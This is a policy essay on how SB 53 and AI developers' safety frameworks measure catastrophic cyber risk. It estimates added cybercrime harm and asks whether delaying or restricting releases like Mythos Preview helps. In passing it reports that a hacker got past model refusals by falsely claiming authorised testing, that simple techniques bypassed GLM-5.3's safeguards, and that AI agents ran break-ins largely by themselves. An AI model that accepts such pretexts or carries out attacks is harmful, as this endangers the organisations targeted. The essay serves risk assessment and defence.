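California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk", but it does not ban any release. The definition of "catastrophic risk" therefore determines which dangers developers have to cover.

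The definition reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

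The definition then excludes risks from information already available "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". Lawmakers added this exemption along with other changes "to address opposition concerns", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Its purpose is sensible, since a developer shouldn't have to report a catastrophic risk just because its model can repeat information from an encyclopaedia.

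The exemption's last few words prevent it from growing with each model release. The law defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, which covers rivals' models, open-weight models and the developer's own earlier ones. If each of ten successive models gave slightly better instructions than the one before, the developer of the tenth would still have to compare its answers with books, papers and websites.

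However, the wording leaves gaps. If someone posts a model's answer on a website, the website may count as a source other than a foundation model, and the exemption could then cover the same answer from the next model. A specialised biology model trained on narrow data might also fall outside the definition of a foundation model, which would let a developer use it for comparison.

The exemption is harder to apply when a model does work for the user. Suppose all the facts about a dangerous procedure are public, and a model selects the relevant ones, adapts them to one person's equipment and works out why an attempt failed. A developer could argue that the model provided only public information. A critic could answer that nobody had published that diagnosis in a similar form. The critic's reading seems closer to the wording, which concerns the form of the information as well as its content,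 but the law does not define "substantially similar".

For cyberattacks, the law refers to the model's "conduct". An AI agent that breaks into a server does more than supply information, so the exemption probably wouldn't apply just because the exploit was public. But this part of the definition covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight. The PaperCut attacker told the agents which countries to avoid and followed up on some of the break-ins, which might count as oversight even though the agents carried out most of the attack. A model that automated nearly every step of an attack could therefore fall outside the definition unless it also automated the last one.

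Another exemption covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute. Many AI agents run attack tools that already exist, so a developer and a regulator could disagree about how much the model contributed.

The single-incident rule leaves out much of the harm that automation is most likely to add. If a tool enabled 100,000 separate thefts of $20,000 each, the total loss would be $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the limit. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend annual updates to the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers, but its review does not include the definition of "catastrophic risk."

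### What developers compare their models with

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main set of safety rules, uses a fixed baseline of unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A model reaches the "High" level for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats compared with that baseline. The baseline excludes later chatbots, so the test counts the combined effect of a series of small improvements. A trial of this is difficult to run, though, because the control group would have to use only tools from 2021. The 2025 laboratory trial let its control group use the internet of that year.

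The framework also tracks a danger only if it is "net new", meaning that people could not already cause the harm with older tools, "including at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". People who argue that an attack is "already available" usually leave out these conditions. A known attack can count as new if AI makes it much cheaper or lets less capable people carry it out.

When OpenAI decides how strong its safeguards must be, it uses a different baseline that includes other companies' models. If a rival releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

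That last condition stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but it would allow safeguards only slightly better than the worst. Suppose OpenAI blocks 95% of dangerous requests and a rival blocks 40%. Cutting OpenAI's rate to 45% would still leave it more protective than the rival, so only the judgement about overall risk would prevent such a large cut. That judgement also depends on a comparison with what attackers can already do, and several companies could each pass it while making a small cut. The clause is defensible because strict safeguards achieve less when attackers can switch to a rival. But if the rival later improved its safeguards, OpenAI's cut would matter more, and the clause does not require OpenAI to reverse it.

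In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with SB 53 and European rules. The framework sorts cyber capabilities into three tiers. The first includes help equivalent to public resources and help with known attack methods. A model moves to the second if it removes bottlenecks for small organisations, for example by automating existing attacks and increasing their number. The framework therefore treats describing a known attack and automating it as different levels of danger.

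Anterola and colleagues compared OpenAI's main rules with those of Google DeepMind and Anthropic as they stood in July 2026.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline for biology | Tools available in 2021 | "Reference scenarios" | None named in the threshold |
| Baseline for cyberattacks | None named | A world without generative AI | No cyber threshold |
| Other developers | Their releases may justify weaker safeguards | Society is protected only if others take similar care | Safety is "a collective action problem" |

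A model meets Anthropic's lower biological threshold if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons. The company has said it is hard to be confident whether a model passes this threshold. The higher threshold covers help with novel weapons. The company said that "many models already" provide significant help under a literal reading of it, and that it will probably revise the wording. Part of the difficulty is that "significantly" means little until someone specifies what resources a person would have without the model.

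The differences had practical effects in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classed the model as High for cyber risk, which triggered extra safeguards. Claude Mythos Preview completed the same attack in six of ten attempts, but Anthropic had no cyber rule for it to trigger. Anthropic restricted access to the model anyway, but outsiders had no published standard to hold the company to.

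OpenAI's rules may also change. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out its highest level of cyber risk in an upcoming model called Astra. Eleven days later, it said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Estimating the increase from test scores

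*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* points out that few published models explain how AI's hacking abilities might lead to harm. The nine models Murray and colleagues published in December 2025 are among the most detailed. Their baseline figures come mostly from the years before criminals widely adopted AI.

For each kind of attack, the researchers estimated the chance of success at each step, assuming the step before it had succeeded. They multiplied these chances to get the overall chance of success for the expected-harm formula.

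To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers used two sets of hacking tests. Cybench has 40 competition puzzles, and BountyBench is based on 40 real software flaws. The researchers asked experts how each baseline number would change if attackers had a model that could solve tests up to a given difficulty. Nine experts answered for one case, ransomware against small companies. Each gave about 50 estimates, discussed them with the group and then revised them. This took eight weeks and cost $10,000, according to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post by SaferAI, which led the work. For the other eight cases, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts.

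In the ransomware case, the simulated experts' estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Three of the four terms are quantities, so these differences multiply. If the simulated experts put each of the three at half the human figure, their estimate of total harm would be an eighth as large. This helps explain why the human experts expected so much more harm from AI.

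The simulated experts expected simple phishing to increase the most, because models could already research targets and write personal emails. That is plausible, but neither set of tests measures persuasion, which Murray and colleagues list as a limitation. The phishing result therefore depends mostly on what Claude assumed about scams and very little on the models' test results.

In the two cases where expected losses fell, the reason was partly technical. Some baseline estimates allowed for rare but very large losses, which raise the average. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges that left out those extremes, so the average fell. A comparison with the baseline is reliable only if both figures are estimated in the same way.

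A ratio also can't measure the increase in a kind of attack that has never happened. If no amateur has ever tried to sabotage a uranium plant, the baseline number of attempts is zero, and multiplying zero by any uplift gives zero. Researchers would have to estimate the new number of attempts directly instead. This matters because giving people an ability they never had may be the most serious effect a tool can have.

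In the comments on SaferAI's post, one reader argued that the models also miss how people respond. Attacks may multiply once they become profitable, and defenders spend more when losses grow. The reader preferred to ask experts directly for the total damage. SaferAI replied that narrow questions are easier to answer and show where experts disagree. The reader answered that if experts agree on every narrow question but not on the total, they disagree about how the parts combine, which a fixed formula hides. SaferAI agreed that its models were too static and hoped to try both methods.

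SaferAI bases its case for publishing uncertain numbers on the history of nuclear power. Critics attacked the first large study of reactor accident probabilities, from 1975, and the US regulator partly rejected it. But the study had found that seemingly minor faults contributed most to the risk, and faults of that kind caused the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

### Counting extra attempts

Anterola and colleagues take a simpler approach, starting from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year and dividing it among ten kinds of attack. For each kind, they estimate how many attempts AI would add, as a share of the existing number, and how often the added attempts would succeed.

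Using separate success rates for existing attackers and for the extra attempts allows for newcomers who succeed less often. For attacks that use unknown flaws against well-defended organisations, the table uses assumed success rates of 20% for existing attackers and 1% for the extra attempts.

The largest row is phishing for login details. It assumes 80 million attempts a year without AI, of which 10% succeed at a cost of $10,000 each, for a total of $80 billion. A model as capable as Mythos Preview, available to the public as an online service, is assumed to add 20% more attempts, and 12% of those succeed:

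80 million × 20% = 16 million extra attempts

16 million × 12% = 1.92 million extra successes

1.92 million × $10,000 = $19.2 billion of added harm

Nobody measured the 20%. Anterola and colleagues chose it to illustrate the method, and the result changes in direct proportion to it.

| Assumed extra attempts | Extra successes at 12% | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96,000 | $0.96 billion |
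| 5% | 480,000 | $4.8 billion |
| 20% | 1.92 million | $19.2 billion |
| 100% | 9.6 million | $96 billion |

The success rate affects this estimate much less than the number of attempts does. If the extra attempts succeeded only 10% of the time, like the existing ones, the added harm would still be $16 billion. About five-sixths of the estimate therefore comes from assuming more attempts, and the rest from assuming a higher success rate.

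The true volume could be much higher or lower. Anterola and colleagues point out that software working by itself could make far more attempts than one would expect from the number of criminals. However, the row's figure is calculated as if every extra success costs as much as the existing ones, which could overstate the harm. Around 2010, thieves had far more banking passwords than money mules, so extra passwords would have added very little harm. The row also leaves out any help AI gives to the existing 80 million attempts. If their success rate rose from 10% to 12% as well, that would add another $16 billion.

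The added harm across all ten rows is $67.9 billion a year, of which $49.65 billion comes from phishing, ordinary malware, business email scams and ransomware against smaller companies. The estimate would still be about $49.9 billion for a model that never completed the simulated network attack. Going from no successes to six in ten, which Anterola and colleagues treat as a major change in capability, raises the total by only 36%.

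The $500 billion starting point is also uncertain. It could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and every result rises or falls with the figure chosen. The figure includes spending on defence, which needn't grow in proportion to attacks. It also dates from early 2026, so it may already include the cost of some crime that AI made possible, although the calculation treats it as the figure for a world without AI.

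The total also assumes that AI does not help defenders. If better defences cancelled half of the harm from the common attacks, the total would fall to about $43 billion. The figures for other kinds of release depend on further assumptions, including that open weights would cause twice as much harm as a public online service.

Anterola and colleagues put most weight on the conclusion that public access to such a model would add more than $1 billion of harm a year. This conclusion survives these changes mainly because $1 billion is so low compared with existing crime. It is only 0.2% of their baseline, and just over 1% more attempts in the phishing row alone would exceed it. They take the figure from SB 53, but the law applies it to a single incident, while they compare it with the yearly total of many small crimes.

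Under their proposed safety rule, a developer would therefore have to add safeguards if its model could complete the simulated network attack even once within a fixed computing budget and a preset number of attempts. The tenth model would face the same test as the first, regardless of what rivals had released. But if open-weight models keep trailing the best closed ones by four to seven months, many models will soon pass, and the test will no longer distinguish releases that add a lot of risk from those that add little.

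## Whether withholding a tool achieves anything

Developers who decide to release a tool often say that someone else will release it anyway. This can mean that an equivalent tool will appear eventually, that it will appear soon, or that it will be just as easy to use. People tend to offer evidence only for the first claim, but the conclusion that withholding the tool achieves nothing depends on all three.

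Even if a similar tool will eventually appear elsewhere, a developer who withholds one could prevent harm in the meantime. The sooner the rival version appears, the less time withholding gains, though a few weeks can still matter. If the rival version is harder to use, it may help only experts.

### What a delay is worth

The value of a delay is the harm avoided per month times the months gained, plus the harm that defenders prevent by repairing vulnerable targets in that time. To avoid double counting, the first term should cover only targets that stay vulnerable throughout the delay, and the second only those that defenders repair before attackers get the tool.

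In this invented example, a developer can hold back an exploit for one month before a rival releases an equally good one. Attackers with the exploit would do $1 million of damage a month to organisations that never update, and $50,000 of damage to each of some organisations that are about to install the patch.

| | Updates install automatically | Almost nobody updates |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly harm avoided at targets that stay vulnerable | $1 million | $1 million |
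| Organisations that patch before they would have been hit | 1,000 | 10 |
| Harm avoided at those organisations | $50 million | $0.5 million |
| Value of the month's delay | $51 million | $1.5 million |

The delay is the same length in both cases, but it is worth 34 times as much where defenders use the time. The $1 million in harm is avoided only if the exploit stops being useful on the same date with or without the delay, for instance when the old machines are replaced. Otherwise the delay only postpones that harm. Anything defenders lose by not having the tool also has to be subtracted from the total.

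### Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is a commercial program that professional testers use to imitate an intruder inside a network. Its owner, Fortra, vets buyers and restricts how they may use it. Criminals still obtained it by stealing older versions and "cracking" them (disabling the licence checks). *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"*, a 2019 blog post defending open release, said that most Cobalt Strike servers on the open internet were running cracked copies. It concluded that restricted release creates a false sense of security.

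Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) linked ransomware families that used cracked copies of the tool to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. Hospitals had to cancel procedures and delay chemotherapy.

On 31 March 2023, a US court allowed Microsoft, Fortra and a healthcare security group to disrupt the servers behind the cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. Two years later, Fortra reported that the number of unauthorised copies it saw in use had fallen by 80%. The partners had seized more than 200 web domains, and the average time from detecting a server to shutting it down was under a week in the United States and under two weeks worldwide. In a separate operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency, investigators flagged 690 internet addresses to service providers, who took down 593 of them, according to The Record's *Malicious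 use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. Fortra told Cybersecurity Dive that the seized domains were generally under US jurisdiction, which limited what the court route could achieve.

Fortra has an interest in reporting success, but other companies also saw a decline. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) found that Cobalt Strike's main component fell to fourth place among the malicious programs in its 2025 investigations, after five years in first. The fall was smaller in Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026), where Cobalt Strike still accounted for more than half of the servers linked to attack tools, down from about two-thirds in 2024. That count includes legitimate servers, and part of the drop came from Recorded Future tracking more tools, so it doesn't contradict Fortra's.

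Some attackers probably switched to other tools. RedGuard's share of the servers rose from about 2% to 5%, and Supershell's from under 0.5% to more than 2%. None of these sources measured whether the total number of break-ins fell.

Criminals got Cobalt Strike through cracked copies despite vetting, but vetting may still have limited or delayed their use of it. Nobody knows how many more criminals would have used it, or how much earlier, if it had been free. Restricting sales also helped later, because Microsoft and Fortra could include copyright claims in their case. The maker of a free tool that anyone may copy couldn't have sued criminals for copying it.

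### The limited release of Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers. It wanted them to secure important software before similar models became widely available, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days*. Anthropic later said that nobody, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

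Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, says that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. But finding flaws was much faster than fixing them. Open-source projects had patched 75 of 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, or 14%.

Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic answered that most of the projects were still within the usual 90 days for a fix, and that publishing details of unpatched flaws would endanger users. It also acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

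The number of flaws found therefore overstates what the head start had achieved by May. Some of the benefit was also available without the restricted model. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which was generally available, to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code.

The choice of partners mattered too. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* calls it sensible to start with the largest software vendors, but points out that industrial control systems, medical devices and regional banking software are different. The model is probably worse at finding flaws in them, though an attacker who knows the field could make up for that. Anthropic later extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, most of which provide critical infrastructure.

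### How long the head start lasted

In August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, making the model available to attackers as well as defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived", and that simple techniques could get around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

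Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and another measurement gives a longer lag. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months before August, which means January or February. Mythos Preview had not been announced by then, so GLM-5.3 may still have been somewhat weaker than Mythos Preview.

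In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. For about $1,000 in computing costs, the model produced an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. Earlier exploits by Xiao and colleagues had worked only outside the full browser.

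Open-weight models can also be easier for attackers to use than the closed models they lag behind. AISI estimated that one long run of its simulated network attack cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. Safeguards hardly interfered when AISI used the open models. AISI also found that the lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025 but had since shrunk, so a restriction now delays attackers for less time than it used to.

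### Whether the restriction was pointless

In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". His main example is a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker was careless enough to edit a résumé on the server used for the attacks, and often gave only vague instructions, leaving the model to work out the rest. In more than 1,000 sessions, the models flagged a total of ten violations, which the hacker got past by claiming to be doing authorised testing. Uren thinks an open-weight model running on the attacker's own computer could now do the same job. He wants governments to concentrate on strengthening targets' defences.

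This is a good argument about ordinary hacking, which attackers could already do without Mythos Preview, but it is weaker for the difficult exploits that set Mythos Preview apart. Uren accepts that Kimi 2.5, the open model he discusses, was worse than the closed models of its time at finding and exploiting flaws, and that open models could not yet run fully automated campaigns on request. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found in July that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which built far fewer exploits than Mythos Preview. So when Uren wrote, about two months of the head start remained. Mozilla's 271 repairs show that a large vendor could fix a lot in that time.

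In the autumn, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, saw little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos Preview had been open-weight in April. A run of critical flaws followed, including the ones in PHP, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his claim, though nervously, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent period.

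A quiet September can't show what would have happened if Mythos Preview had been released openly in April, because by September defenders had been using it for months. If that head start worked, GLM-5.3 should have done less damage than Mythos Preview would have. But the quiet doesn't prove that the head start worked, since criminals are often slow to adopt new tools. The PHP flaws are also weak evidence against open weights, because the security company Wiz found the first of them with the help of closed models from Google and OpenAI, according to a timeline reproduced by Willison (2026).

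### When a rumour is enough

Coordinated disclosure usually involves an embargo, an agreement to keep a flaw quiet until a fix is ready. But open-source projects often work on the fix in public and rely on outsiders not noticing what it repairs. Anil Madhavapeddy's project handled a flaw this way in August 2026. CIRCL's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026) records that someone reported the flaw on 11 August, the proposed fix became public on the 14th, and the project released the fix on the 20th.

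The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reports that Madhavapeddy told users attackers normally took a few days to react, so releasing a fix within a week or two was reasonable. This time the probes began within about ten minutes. In Madhavapeddy's own test, Claude Fable refused to write the exploit, but the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote it in under a minute from a vague description, according to tl;dr sec. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Madhavapeddy's conclusion that open-source projects will have to change how they respond to security flaws.

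An embargo keeps the details of a flaw secret, which helps only if attackers need those details. If a hint is enough, the embargo fails as soon as an outsider learns roughly where to look. A longer embargo is then riskier because it leaves more time for a hint to leak or for someone else to find the flaw. Amazon recorded the first attempted attack 54 days after Wiz reported the flaws in PHP, and PHP's developers released their patches on day 58. Nobody has established whether that attacker had heard about the flaws or found them independently.

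Shortening embargoes is difficult when maintainers have more reports to handle. The maintainer of rclone, a file-copying program, told Willison's readers on the forum Hacker News that the project had received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in the past month. About three-quarters contained something worth investigating. Maintainers then face a dilemma, because fixing a flaw openly protects the users who update but also shows attackers where the flaw was. PentesterLab (2026) compares this to the dilemma of wartime codebreakers, who sometimes left intelligence unused so that the enemy wouldn't realise its code was broken.

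According to one of Schneier's readers, Madhavapeddy's proposals include developing fixes privately, shipping updates continuously and having the networks that deliver websites block attacks until servers are patched. All of these would protect users sooner after the first hint of a flaw. But the evidence so far that a hint is enough to build an exploit comes mainly from fairly simple flaws. In the June tests on Firefox and Windows, Claude Opus 4.8 usually failed to build an exploit even when it had the complete fix, so a rumour may still not be enough for harder flaws.

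### Partial measures

Delaying the release of exploit code after a patch now helps mainly when the flaw is hard to exploit, since AI agents can quickly work out simple exploits from the fix. A short delay in releasing a whole model leaves little time to fix the flaws it finds. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai used its two-week delay to have vetted security partners evaluate the model. One serious flaw found by Mythos Preview took about two weeks to patch. At that pace, even a partner who found a flaw on the first day would have had almost no time to get the update to users before the model's release.

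Vetted access works better for a service than for a program that customers install. Criminals could steal copies of Fortra's program from its customers, whereas customers of a closed model never receive its weights. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets approved professionals use its models without some of the safeguards against hacking. Checking who they are should be safer than accepting a user's claim to be authorised, which was all the hacker in Uren's example had.

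Vetting also leaves out legitimate users who lack the right connections. Madhavapeddy publicly asked for access to Mythos Preview on behalf of the volunteers behind the OCaml programming language, who had to defend their code with weaker models. Approved users also have to keep what they receive safe, as with tiered access to sensitive biological data. The 2019 blog post on attack tools points out that even the US National Security Agency lost control of its hacking tools, which a group called the Shadow Brokers published.

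Recorded Future names ease of use as one reason for Cobalt Strike's popularity, which supports Litvak's advice to leave attack tools hard to use. But the hacker in Uren's example needed little understanding of their own, because the AI model supplied it.
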